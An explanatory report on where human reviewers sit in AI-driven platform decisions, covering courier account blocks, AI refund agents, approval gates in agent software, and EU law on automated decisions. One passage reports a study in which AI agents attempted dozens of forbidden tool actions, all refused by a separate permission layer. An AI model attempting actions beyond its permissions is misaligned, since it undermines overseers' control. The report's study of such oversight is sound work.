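# Human checkpoints in AI-supported decisions for remote and platform-based service work

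## AI decisions in remote and platform work, and the people who check them

Remote and platform-based service work is paid work that companies assign and manage over the internet. Some of it is done in person, such as delivering meals or driving passengers. The rest is done on a screen, often in the worker's own home, and includes customer chat, translation, design and other freelance jobs, and content review (checking posts, pictures or listings against a company's rules). Much of this work runs on software that makes or prepares decisions. At certain points, called checkpoints, companies have people approve, change, stop or reverse what the software does.

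The ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, defines a digital labour platform in its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise paid work, online or at a particular location. The treaty cannot enter into force before mid-2027. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), platforms use such systems to match customers with workers, assign tasks, monitor and evaluate workers, and decide on bonuses, sanctions and account suspensions. This is usually called algorithmic management.

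### How many people, and how many decisions

The most often quoted figure, 43 million platform workers in the EU, began as a forecast. In December 2021 the Commission put the number at over 28 million and, relying on a study by the consultancy PPMI, expected 43 million in 2025. Five years later, writers present the forecast as a count. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) do so in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, with a link to the Council of the EU's website, but the Council's *Five key questions about platform workers in the EU* gives 43 million only as the number expected for 2025.

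Representative surveys find far fewer platform workers. They consistently put platform work at 2–5% of EU employment, about the size of temporary agency work, according to *Online platform work in the European Union* (2026) by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. In a 2022 pilot survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 3% of people aged 15 to 64 had done some platform work in the previous twelve months. With roughly 200 million people in work in the EU, 2–5% is about 4 to 10 million. That is far below both 28 million and 43 million, and the surveys are probably the safer guide to how many people do this work in a given year. The worldwide total is even less certain. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) gives a range of 154 to 435 million online gig workers and warns that no reliable data sources exist.

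The number of decisions to check matters at least as much as the number of workers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 38,000 customer service workers in 2024 and handled up to a million chats a day during big sales. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats alone on more ordinary days. If an AI system handled all one million chats on a peak day and got one in a hundred wrong, there would be 10,000 bad outcomes.

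### A refund and a blocked account

Companies use AI both to decide things for customers and to decide things about workers. An example of each will do for most purposes.

A customer writes that a blender arrived cracked and asks for a refund. An AI agent (a language model that can look up orders and trigger payments as well as write replies) runs the chat and decides whether to grant it. A remote worker supervises the agent and can take over the conversation.

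A food delivery platform runs fraud software on its couriers' accounts. One courier has logged in from a new phone, and his latest selfie matches his profile picture poorly. These signs suggest he may have rented his account to someone else, so the software gives it a high fraud score. If the score stands, the platform blocks the account temporarily or permanently, which the industry calls deactivation.

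The two decisions differ in whom a mistake harms and how badly. A customer wrongly denied a refund loses the price of a blender and can write in again the next day. Simet and Bacciarelli write that workers "can lose their income overnight when an app switches them off". The harm depends on how much of their income comes from the app. The EU's Joint Research Centre found that platform work was the main job for only about 20% of those who did any, but in Eurofound's survey of people who work entirely online, roughly half relied on it as their main livelihood. The EU's Platform Work Directive, due in national law by 2 December 2026, applies to cases like the courier's but not to customer refunds.

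### From data to a decision

Software that scores, ranks, recommends or drafts a decision is decision support, whether or not a person then makes the decision. Some writers reserve the term for systems that only advise, but both kinds of system work in much the same way.

The software starts with data, which for the courier might be logins, locations, selfies and delivery times, and for the refund the customer's messages, the order record and the shop's returns policy. It turns the data into a number for the courier and a draft reply with a proposed payment for the refund. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's in-house privacy authority, stresses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a suggestion on a reviewer's screen is already the product of a series of smaller automated steps, such as choosing which data are relevant and drawing inferences from them.

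A threshold then turns the output into an action. The platform might block every account that scores 80 or more out of 100. For refunds, the threshold could be a sum of money, with anything under €30 paid at once, or a confidence score, which is the software's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Somebody at the company picks these numbers. A system can register high uncertainty and still act on its output, unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person. The EDPS says people often wrongly assume that an uncertain system will pass the case on.

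Every threshold produces two kinds of error. A false alarm is a case the software flags although nothing is wrong, such as an honest courier with a score of 85. A missed case is one it should have flagged but didn't, such as a rented-out account with a score of 40. With refunds, a false alarm is a genuine claim the agent turns down as suspicious, and a missed case is a bogus claim it pays. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, and lowering it does the opposite. Better software can reduce both kinds of error.

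Reliability is the share of decisions that are right after any human review, so it measures the software and the people together.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 courier accounts, 100 of which are being used by unauthorised people. The software correctly flags 80 of those 100, but it also flags 2% of the 9,900 legitimate accounts, which is 198.

| What the platform does | Honest couriers blocked | Bad accounts missed | Reliability |
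|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nobody | 0 | 100 | 99.0% |
| Blocks every flagged account | 198 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Has a reviewer decide each flagged account, right 9 times in 10 | about 20 | 28 | 99.5% |
| Has a reviewer who agrees with every flag | 198 | 20 | 97.8% |

Even with an error rate of only 2% on honest accounts, about seven in ten of the flagged couriers have done nothing wrong, because honest couriers far outnumber dishonest ones. Blocking nobody also scores higher on reliability than using the fraud software alone. Hardly any platform would stop looking for fraud as a result, because blocking an honest courier and missing a dishonest one are not equally harmful.

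If *F* is the harm from blocking an honest courier and *M* is the harm from missing a bad account, automatic blocking beats doing nothing only when 198*F* + 20*M* is less than 100*M*. This means that a missed account has to do about two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful block. Whether it does depends on whose losses are counted, because missed fraud mostly hurts the platform and wrongful blocks mostly hurt couriers. A company that counts only its own losses will tend to set the threshold for blocking lower than couriers would, and this won't be visible in its reliability figure.

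In the table's example, a reviewer who sees only flagged accounts can clear honest couriers but will never find the 20 bad accounts below the threshold.

### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" is the common phrase for a person at a checkpoint, but it is used for very different arrangements. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, reviews American bills that rely on the idea and finds it unclear whether a person must be involved by default or only on request, and whether that person makes the initial decision or only hears the appeal. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) uses the phrase for AI that assists people, AI that hands over to people at key moments, and AI whose finished work people check. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies it only where the AI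 makes most of the decisions and calls in a person for exceptions, and uses "AI-in-the-loop" where a person keeps the final say.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a cleaner test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision can take effect without them, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead by default but they could have stopped or changed it. Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch.

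If the courier's platform blocks an account only after a reviewer clicks "confirm", the reviewer is in the loop. If the platform shows the reviewer the score and blocks the account after 24 hours unless she objects, she is on the loop. On a quiet day, the courier wouldn't notice which system was in use. He would if the reviewer had a backlog of 500 cases, because the first system lets every unreviewed courier keep working, including the dishonest ones, while the second blocks them all once the 24 hours pass.

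The worker who watches the AI agent handle a refund is on the loop, since the agent will pay or refuse without her. If she takes over the chat, its outcome depends on her, but Baum and Laux would still class her role in the overall process as corrective. The same worker can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others during a single shift. A shop might require her approval for refunds above €200 and let her watch the smaller ones, so it makes little sense to ask whether a company "has a human in the loop" without naming the decision.

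Neither position guarantees that the person thinks about each decision. Baum and Laux's definition would still count someone whose sign-off is compulsory as a gate, even if they click through by routine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that approving every case gives the strongest control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while watching for exceptions preserves speed but depends on an alertness that fades. It also describes a human *over* the loop, who sets the goals and reviews results in bulk, and who therefore learns late about harm to any one customer or courier. The EDPS concludes that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

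### Who does the checking

The person who reviews an AI's decisions is often another remote worker rather than a manager with time and authority. The people who supervised the AI agent on Taobao were independent gig workers on phones or computers, and Alibaba paid them by the chat. For chats they handled themselves, it multiplied this pay by a quality bonus. For standard chats that went to the AI, they earned the same amount per chat whether the agent finished the job or they had to step in. Wang and colleagues describe this as part of the set-up and don't emphasize it, but it gives workers a clear incentive not to step in, because a takeover earns nothing extra and takes time they could spend on other paid chats.

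A reviewer like this may check what an AI decides for customers while other software scores her own work. Eurofound's survey of 3,830 online platform workers in 15 EU countries found 43% under what it calls comprehensive control, which combines close surveillance, game-like incentives and little freedom over the work. The survey used a convenience sample, so this percentage may not hold for online workers in general. A reviewer under such control may have good reasons not to delay the queue, and she may also be blamed when things go wrong. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way workers absorb responsibility for a system's failures. Khan also asks what pressure workers are under to accept a recommendation and whether they have any right to reject it.

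A company that wants a person to check its AI therefore has to decide when she does so, such as before a refund goes out or after a customer complains. It also has to choose which decisions she reviews, since nobody can read a million chats a day, though a platform could review 278 flagged couriers. And it needs to find out whether she makes the final decisions more reliable or is like the reviewer in the last row of the table.

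## Where a checkpoint can sit in a workflow

A company can involve a person at five points in a decision. At intake, a person decides which cases the AI may handle. An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person approves it. Live monitoring lets a person watch the AI work and take over partway through. In an audit sample, a person checks randomly selected decisions after they have taken effect. Review on request happens when the affected customer or worker asks for it.

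| Placement | Who or what triggers it | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting at intake | A routing rule, for every case | Almost none for cases the AI keeps, the normal queue for the rest |
| Approval gate | Usually a rule, sometimes the AI itself | The reviewer's whole queue, for every case behind the gate |
| Live monitoring with takeover | An alarm, or the person watching | None unless she takes over |
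| Audit sample | A random draw | None, but an error stands until the audit finds it |
| Review on request | The person affected | None before the decision, days or weeks after it |

### Before the action

On Taobao, sorting chats at intake kept most of them away from the AI agent. Wang and colleagues describe how Alibaba classed each incoming chat as either a standard problem, which the agent could take, or a non-standard one, which went straight to a worker. In August 2024, fewer than one in ten chats counted as standard. A company using today's models would presumably give the AI a larger share of chats.

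Sorting prevents the AI's mistakes only on the cases it never receives, and it can't repair any mistakes because it happens before the AI acts. It also depends on a good routing rule. If a customer writes that her blender arrived cracked and that she cut her hand on it, a rule that checks only for the word "refund" will send an injury complaint to the AI. A courier platform can also sort cases, such as by sending a person every case that rests on a selfie mismatch alone. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) lists unclear, badly lit photos and out-of-date profile pictures among the common missteps with its photo check, and neither involves fraud.

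An approval gate lets the AI work on a case but not act on it until a person approves. In the example of the 10,000 courier accounts, if the accounts stayed open during the review, the honest couriers whom the reviewer cleared would never know that the software had flagged them. The reviewer would not see any cases the software missed. The EDPS considers human oversight most consequential before an output takes effect, because a person can still prevent the harm.

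### While the AI works, and afterwards

Alibaba assigned each chat the AI agent handled to a particular worker, who remained responsible for finishing it and could follow it on a dedicated screen. Because workers could not watch everything, software also monitored the chats and raised an alarm when one seemed likely to fail. The worker could take over in response to an alarm or on her own judgement, but she had little time to do so, since the average chat in Wang and colleagues' data lasted 462 seconds, or just under eight minutes. To prevent a mistaken refusal of a refund, for example, she would have to step in before the agent sent it. Once the customer had read the refusal, she could only reverse it and apologise.

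Live monitoring does little to help the courier. A person can watch a chat as it unfolds over minutes, but software blocks an account instantly, which leaves nothing to monitor.

An audit sample comes too late to stop the errors it finds. The EDPS calls sampling "inherently retrospective" and adds that errors may go unnoticed for people whose cases aren't picked. An auditor who finds a wrongly refused refund can still pay it, but will struggle to recover one that the agent shouldn't have paid. She can reopen an honest courier's account, but can't give him back the weeks of work he missed. But a random sample can include accounts the software never flagged, so it can find some of the 20 bad accounts below the threshold. Only about one unflagged account in 490 is bad, so she will have to check many honest ones first. An audit is probably most useful for showing the company where its software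 or threshold is wrong, so that it can prevent similar errors later.

Review on request can only correct an error after it happens, and only if the person affected notices and reports it. It therefore covers many false alarms but almost no missed cases, since a customer who got a refund on a bogus claim won't complain. Customers can easily ask again. In the Taobao data, 43% of chats were followed by another contact about the same issue within seven days, though many of those customers may have been chasing an answer rather than disputing one. The courier faces a slower procedure. In Colorado, Uber gives drivers 30 days to appeal and itself 14 days to reply, unless circumstances outside its control require longer. Another Uber page on deactivation reviews allows 15 days, with one possible extension of 15 more.

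### How software pauses for a person

An approval gate needs a program that can pause partway through a case, wait for hours or days, and then resume the same case. LangGraph, a toolkit for building AI agents from the company LangChain, has a function for this called an interrupt. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a small example, an assistant that answers policy questions such as whether a firm can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. It mentions customer support as another use but doesn't build an example. The same steps would carry over fairly easily to a case where the cracked blender cost €240 and the shop wants a person to approve any refund above €200.

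1. The agent drafts a decision, here a refund of €240, and the program stores it in the case's "state", a running record of the case.
2. Another piece of code rates the risk, and a short routing rule reads the rating. A low-risk case goes straight through, while a high-risk one goes to review.
3. The program calls the interrupt. LangGraph saves the state under an ID and the run stops.
4. The reviewer receives the draft, the risk level and the relevant passages of company policy. For a refund she would also need the order and the customer's photo.
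5. She approves or refuses, with comments if she likes. The program finds the saved state by its ID and adds her answer. In the code that Pearson and colleagues give, an answer without an explicit approval counts as a refusal.
6. The run resumes, applies her comments, finalises the decision and writes a decision record.

Pearson and colleagues also describe what happens when a developer leaves parts of this out. Without the saved state, a high-risk case can't finish after the pause because the program has nothing to resume. If the review step is missing, the case can finish and show up as "completed" even though the decision on record no longer matches what a reviewer would have approved. They give this as a design warning and did not measure how often it happens. The missing review is the more worrying fault because an unreviewed case looks like any other finished case, whereas a customer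 will eventually complain about a stuck one.

A gate also covers only the actions a developer has put behind it. LangChain offers a ready-made gate that pauses an agent when it tries to use particular tools, for example to write a file or change a database. Paying a refund would be a tool call of this kind, but refusing one may only involve sending the customer a message, in which case the program never pauses. Unless the developer adds a separate check, the gate protects the shop from wrongly paying refunds but doesn't protect customers from being wrongly refused them.

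A checkpoint shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) places it in a separate layer of software that every tool call must pass through. In one set of tests, the researchers showed agents tools that the agents had no permission to use. The agents attempted between 45 and 86 forbidden actions in each of three scenarios, and the layer refused them all. This was a small prototype, and Luo and Leon-Garcia say the counts are not a security evaluation. In their design, a fixed rule can trigger a review, as can an agent that needs clarification or the coordinating software when costs or odd behaviour build up.

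### Time-outs and defaults

A gate also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer never replies. LangChain states that a paused LangGraph run waits indefinitely until somebody resumes it. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, recommends a time-out. In its expense-claim examples, the program sends a reminder after four hours, notifies a manager after 24, and lets the request expire after seven days. The program can then pass the case to someone else or reject it automatically, but the sample code stops with an error, which leaves the expense unpaid.

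Rejecting by default is reasonable for an expense claim, at least from the company's side. In the blender case, a customer would lose her refund because a reviewer was off sick. For the courier, the effect depends on what the reviewer was supposed to approve. If the software has proposed a block, an automatic rejection leaves him free to work. If the platform has already suspended him and the request is to let him back in, an automatic rejection or an indefinite wait shuts him out for good, although nobody has decided that he did anything wrong.

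A time-out that approves by default removes the gate altogether and leaves the reviewer on the loop.

### One action or a batch

An agent can propose several actions at once. By default, LangChain's ready-made approval gate pauses once and lists them all, and the reviewer's answers must be returned in the same order. If a review screen re-sorted a list of proposed refunds by amount, an approval could therefore be applied to the wrong refund. LangChain now recommends a separate pause for each action in new agents and plans to make this the default. However, if someone answers several separate pauses together and one answer is invalid, the other actions can run while still showing as pending. Answering them again runs them a second time, so a customer would be refunded twice.

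LangChain's tool requires a decision on each action. A "confirm all" button for 278 flagged couriers would let a reviewer sign off on every block without deciding each case, so the blocking would in effect be automatic. Asking for approval of every minor action also encourages rubber-stamping, and the requests add up quickly. The supply-chain scenario that Luo and Leon-Garcia tested produced about nine per run. Bulk approval makes most sense when the cases are alike and a mistake would cost little, as with fifty €10 refunds for the same late delivery.

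When a mistake would be expensive, a company can require two people to agree on the decision. One can check the other's decision, or they can judge the case separately. The EDPS notes that separate judgements reduce the influence of whoever decides first. Cloudflare's sample code for multiple approvers rejects a second approval from the same person, a check that a developer could easily forget to add.

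### Changes between approval and action

A case can change while it waits for review. If the reviewer takes two days over the blender, a colleague might send the customer a replacement in the meantime. LangChain advises developers to recheck outside facts such as prices, stock and policy after a long pause, before the program acts on the approval. When LangGraph resumes, it restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code makes a payment, the program will pay once before anyone has approved it and again when the step restarts.

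A conditional gate can let an action through even after a reviewer has refused it. A developer using LangChain's tool can set a condition for pausing, such as a refund above €200, and the program checks the condition again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer holds, the program carries out the action regardless of the reviewer's answer. For example, a refund in dollars might be worth €201 on Monday, when the program pauses, and €199 on Tuesday, when the reviewer rejects it. The program would still issue the refund. LangChain tells developers to use only conditions that give the same result both times.

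Reviewers can also edit a proposed action before it runs, for example by cutting the refund from €240 to €120. LangChain warns that a large edit may lead the model to reconsider and use the tool again. If a separate system handles approvals, LangChain advises submitting a changed request as a new one.

### What the log has to show

If the customer or the courier later disputes the decision, the log will be the main evidence that a review took place. Cloudflare's sample log records the case, the decision, who made it, when, and optionally why. It lacks other details that a courier challenging a block would want. The decision can only be "approved" or "rejected", so a request that timed out has no entry of its own, and there is no place to record what the reviewer was shown or how long she spent on the case.

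An approval in a log may not have come from a person. Luo and Leon-Garcia had a script approve every request so that their tests could run unattended, and they marked those approvals as automatic. Without that label, the log would have looked as if a person had approved every request. They know of no widely adopted standard for how a checkpoint should pause, what it should show the reviewer or how it should represent the reviewer's answer, so each developer currently decides these things alone.

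### Suspended first, reviewed later

Some platforms suspend a worker's account while they investigate a problem, then decide whether to reinstate or close it. If software imposes the suspension and a person makes the permanent decision, a courier stops earning before anyone has reviewed the case, even though a flow chart will show an approval gate before any permanent block.

Uber tells drivers and couriers that they may lose access temporarily "while we investigate the report or review documents", and it acknowledges that even a temporary loss can be disruptive. Uber's *Fraudulent Use Policy*, in a version from 2024 or earlier, also lets the company withhold earnings linked to suspected fraud until its review is complete. On another page, Uber promises that "there will always be a manual human review" but also says that it may have to remove access, temporarily or permanently, without advance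 notice. Both statements can be true if the review comes after the removal. Uber says only that it uses both automated and manual systems to detect fraud, so it is unclear how often software alone imposes the suspension.

Whether a suspended courier can appeal may depend on how Uber defines "deactivation". Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) uses the word for a permanent loss of access and describes most access problems as temporary. Uber's Colorado policy generally applies it to any loss of access lasting at least three days in a row, and limits the in-app Review Center to people whose accounts Uber has deactivated. A courier suspended for two days over a selfie therefore seems to have no formal appeal under that policy and can only contact customer support.

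*Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) reports on a Chicago-area driver who says she lost money after Uber mistakenly marked her temporary licence as fraudulent. Uber told Knowles and Green that the cause was not "AI", which leaves open whether a person or some simpler program made the mistake. The distinction made little difference to the driver, because she was off the platform before anyone reviewed the decision. The EDPS gives a similar example from policing, in which a system picks out suspects for arrest and officers release some of them after a human assessment that takes place only once they have been arrested.

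The trade-off in the fraud example is the same as for automatic blocking, but measured in days. Suppose the platform suspends all 278 flagged couriers and takes three days to review each case. The 198 honest couriers lose a combined 594 days of access, even if the reviewer clears them all. If the platform instead leaves the accounts open during the review, the 80 bad accounts stay in use for a combined 240 days. Suspending first is therefore better only if a day's use of a bad account does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a day's suspension of an honest courier, the same ratio as before.

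The length of the queue doesn't affect that ratio, because a longer wait increases both sides in proportion. Faster reviews reduce the harm under either policy, but they don't change which policy is better. This assumes that every lost day does equal harm. For a courier with rent due, the fifth day without income is probably worse than the first, which counts against suspending people when the queue is long.

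Suspending an account before investigating is plainly right in some cases. If a passenger reports that a driver is drunk, letting the driver keep working could kill someone, and Uber notes that the law can require it to suspend an account while it investigates. A rented-out account is harder to judge, because the person using it may be harmless or may be someone who would fail the background check.

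A platform can also start with a smaller step. Uber says it sometimes restricts only one kind of work, so a courier with a problem on alcohol deliveries can still deliver food. It also shows drivers some of the reports against them and lets them respond before it decides. The platform could ask the courier with the new phone for a fresh selfie, which would take him a minute if he is honest, and remove his access only if he failed the check or ignored the request.

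A checkpoint can prevent harm only if the reviewer acts before the first harmful effect, which may come well before the decision the company calls final. When a platform suspends a courier, the first harmful effect is the suspension itself. A reviewer who looks at the case three days later can reopen the courier's account, but the platform would have to pay him separately for the three days he lost.

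## Decisions a person must take, and decisions a person must review on request

If a company required a person to approve every automated decision, it would lose most of what it gained from automating. If a reviewer needed two minutes per chat, checking a million chats on one of Taobao's busiest days would take about 33,000 hours, a full shift for more than 4,000 people. Reviewing the 278 flagged couriers would take about 70 hours at 15 minutes per case. Companies and legislators therefore have to settle which decisions a person must take, and which ones software may take if a person reviews them on request.

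### Four criteria

Four properties of a decision bear on that choice: how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it, whether the decision calls for discretion, and whether the person affected can contest it.

The argument from severity is that the more a wrong decision would harm someone, the more a company should spend on preventing it. The preamble of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gives the serious impact on workers as the reason a person must always take the decision to block an account. The main objection is the cost of review, because a platform often can't tell which couriers depend on the app for their income and so has to review every block to protect those who would suffer most. Judging severity one decision at a time also misses small harms that add up.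 An AI agent that wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds of €30 costs customers €300,000, although none of them has lost much.

Reversibility matters because correcting a decision later is sometimes almost as good as getting it right the first time. A shop can pay a wrongly refused refund a week late, but a courier can't get back a lost week of work. Waiting for a reviewer can also do irreversible harm, for example when an unauthorised person keeps delivering while the case is in a queue. Wrongly paid refunds are hard to recover too, yet hardly anyone would hold up every €10 payment for approval. Irreversibility alone is therefore a weak reason to require a person's approval before acting, but it becomes a strong one when the harm is also large and acting too soon does more lasting damage than acting too late.

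Decisions need human discretion when the software's data lacks important facts. For example, a courier may have logged in from a new phone because someone stole his old one, and his selfie may match poorly because he has just had dental surgery. A person can ask him what happened and judge whether his explanation is believable.

But people judge inconsistently. In the example of the flagged couriers, the reviewer was right nine times in ten. Two such reviewers, working separately and making unrelated mistakes, would disagree whenever exactly one of them was wrong, which is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18% of cases. For about 50 of the 278 couriers, the result would depend on which reviewer opened the file. Software has the advantage of giving the same answer to the same data, though it may also reject every badly lit photo. I expect a person to add most where she can find out something new, and to add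 mainly variation where the record already contains everything relevant, as when the question is whether a parcel arrived before six.

The last criterion is whether the person affected can contest the decision. A customer who is refused a refund knows about the refusal and can dispute it, but a courier whom the software never offers a good job doesn't know that the job existed. Where people can spot and dispute a mistake, review on request may be enough. But people with time, confidence and a good command of the language find it easier to complain, and they are not necessarily the people the software treats worst.

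Some decisions don't need a person's approval in advance, even though nobody can contest them. A reviewer could not sensibly approve thousands of job offers an hour, and she would learn little from one offer about whether the software was treating a courier unfairly over a month. She would learn more by auditing a sample or comparing many workers.

The criteria support requiring a person to make the decision mainly where a mistake would be severe and correcting it later would not undo most of the harm. The case is stronger when the decision requires discretion. For most other decisions, review on request is enough if the person affected can realistically use it.

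### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, bases the need for human involvement mostly on how severely a decision affects someone. *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, as reproduced on GDPR.eu, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, as the courier's fraud score does.

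A company may leave such a decision to software only if doing so is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 comes close to banning solely automated decisions, but in the many cases these exceptions cover, a customer or courier can insist only that a person review the decision, not that a person make it.

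The consent exception is of little use to platforms in decisions about workers. According to the preamble of the Platform Work Directive, workers often can't refuse consent without harming their relationship with the platform, so platforms shouldn't process their data on that basis. For most account blocks, that leaves platforms with the contract exception. On a strict reading of that exception, automation isn't necessary if the platform could reasonably have hired reviewers.

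Article 22 also restricts solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. Such decisions require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A platform that blocks a courier based on a face match of his selfie may therefore find it harder to justify the decision than one that blocks him for logging in from two cities at once.

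None of this applies if a person had a real part in the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated where it happens without human intervention. In cases brought by Uber drivers, Dutch courts have considered the separate question of how much a person must do for their involvement to count.

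The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its version would set out when companies may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi, the European digital rights network, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, seem to have agreed. By March 2026 their first draft no longer changed the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

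The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note explaining the next draft, keeps the prohibition but still makes a smaller change. It clarifies that automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision instead. This would remove the strict reading above, so a platform could no longer lose simply because reviewers were available. The platform would still have to show some kind of necessity and offer human intervention afterwards.

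On 4 December 2026, Article 22 still applied in its original form. The Council had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, but talks can start only once the European Parliament has adopted its own, as the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The Directive goes further than the GDPR for platform workers. Under Article 10(5), a person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision of "equivalent detriment". The article makes no exception for contracts or consent. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person has to be in the loop, so giving a reviewer 24 hours to object to a block would not be enough.

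Article 11 covers a wider range of decisions but gives workers weaker rights over them.

| Decision about a worker | Must a person take it? | What the worker can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting, suspending or closing the account, or ending the contract | Yes | Written reasons by the day it takes effect, and a reply to a review request within two weeks |
| Refusing to pay for work done | Only if the harm is equivalent to a block | The same |
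| Changing an essential part of the contract | Only if the harm is equivalent to a block | The same |
| Other significant decisions, such as offering jobs or setting their price | Usually not | An oral or written explanation without undue delay, and a reply to a review request within two weeks |

Workers can also discuss a decision with a contact person at the platform. These rules apply whether the software made the decision or only supported it, so a platform can't avoid explaining a block by pointing out that a reviewer clicked "confirm". Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying once a person has a meaningful part in the decision.

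The Directive's preamble broadly defines a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to jobs. There is no minimum length. A platform that lets software suspend a courier for three days before a person reviews the decision therefore seems to break Article 10(5), even if the reviewer is careful and pays him for the lost time.

The same rule applies to some of the milder alternatives to suspension. Software can ask the courier for a new selfie, since the request doesn't stop him working. But if he fails the check, a person must make the decision to remove his access. A person must also make the decision to bar him only from alcohol deliveries, because that limits his access to jobs. A platform might argue that holding him at a login screen for two minutes is a security step, not a decision to restrict his account. That seems reasonable,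 but much less so if the hold lasts two days, and the courts will have to decide how long is too long.

Emergencies are the strongest argument against such a broad rule. If a passenger reports a drunk driver at two in the morning, the report should not wait until the office opens. Article 10(5) makes no exception for this, so a ride-hailing platform needs someone on duty at night who can suspend an account within minutes. A large company can afford that, but a small one may find it expensive. The small company's night reviewer will probably suspend the driver before investigating, much as the software would have done.

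The Directive also protects the people who do the checking. Article 10(2) requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override those decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this job. Since the text refers to dismissal "or its equivalent", it should also cover a freelance reviewer who stops receiving work after overturning too many blocks. Article 11 requires the same competence, training and authority for the contact persons who explain decisions to workers, but doesn't repeat the protection from dismissal. Neither rule applies to the worker who supervises refunds, unless she also oversees decisions about platform workers.

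#### Two weeks from when?

A platform must answer a request for review within two weeks of receiving it. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to correct it without delay and within two weeks of *adopting* the decision.

The two deadlines don't fit together well. If a platform blocks a courier on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply, but it should already have corrected an unlawful block by 15 March. The explanation may be that the platform is supposed to find its own mistakes without waiting for a complaint. The mismatch may also just be clumsy drafting, since the preamble gives no fixed limit for corrections and says only that they should come without undue delay.

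The block stays in force during the review, because nothing in Article 11 suspends it. If the platform can't put things right, it must offer adequate compensation, which would presumably include the income the courier lost. But this duty applies only if the decision infringed his rights. An honest mistake about a blurry photo might not qualify unless the courier can point to a right it infringed, such as one under data protection or labour law.

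#### The self-employed

Many couriers and drivers are self-employed, and Article 10(5) protects them too. Article 11 does not apply to those who count as "business users" under an older EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects traders who reach consumers through online intermediaries. Such a courier can still insist that a person takes the decision to block him, but he must use the older law's rules on reasons and complaints instead of the Directive's two-week review. Whether he is a business user depends on how the platform organises the service and on whose behalf he works.

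The Commission wanted to use the digital omnibus to repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which could have left a gap here. The draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May keeps the Regulation's provisions on suspensions and internal complaints, partly because the Directive refers to them.

Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the Directive as far as personal data is concerned. They can fine a platform that breaks these rules up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

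### Where the Directive has become national law

The directive binds governments, which had to write its rules into national law by 2 December 2026. Most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had written the rules into law by late November. After the deadline, the Hungarian news site 444, relying on a survey by EUobserver, listed the same three countries and Lithuania.

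According to 444, about ten more countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published a work plan, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the Directive. Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft law. The French labour minister had admitted that France would be late.

The directive's right to a human decision is therefore hard for a courier in Berlin to use, because under general EU law he can't normally enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. He can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state, though it has exceptions and a vaguer test of a significant effect. A courier in Milan should be able to use Italy's national version of the directive's stronger rule.

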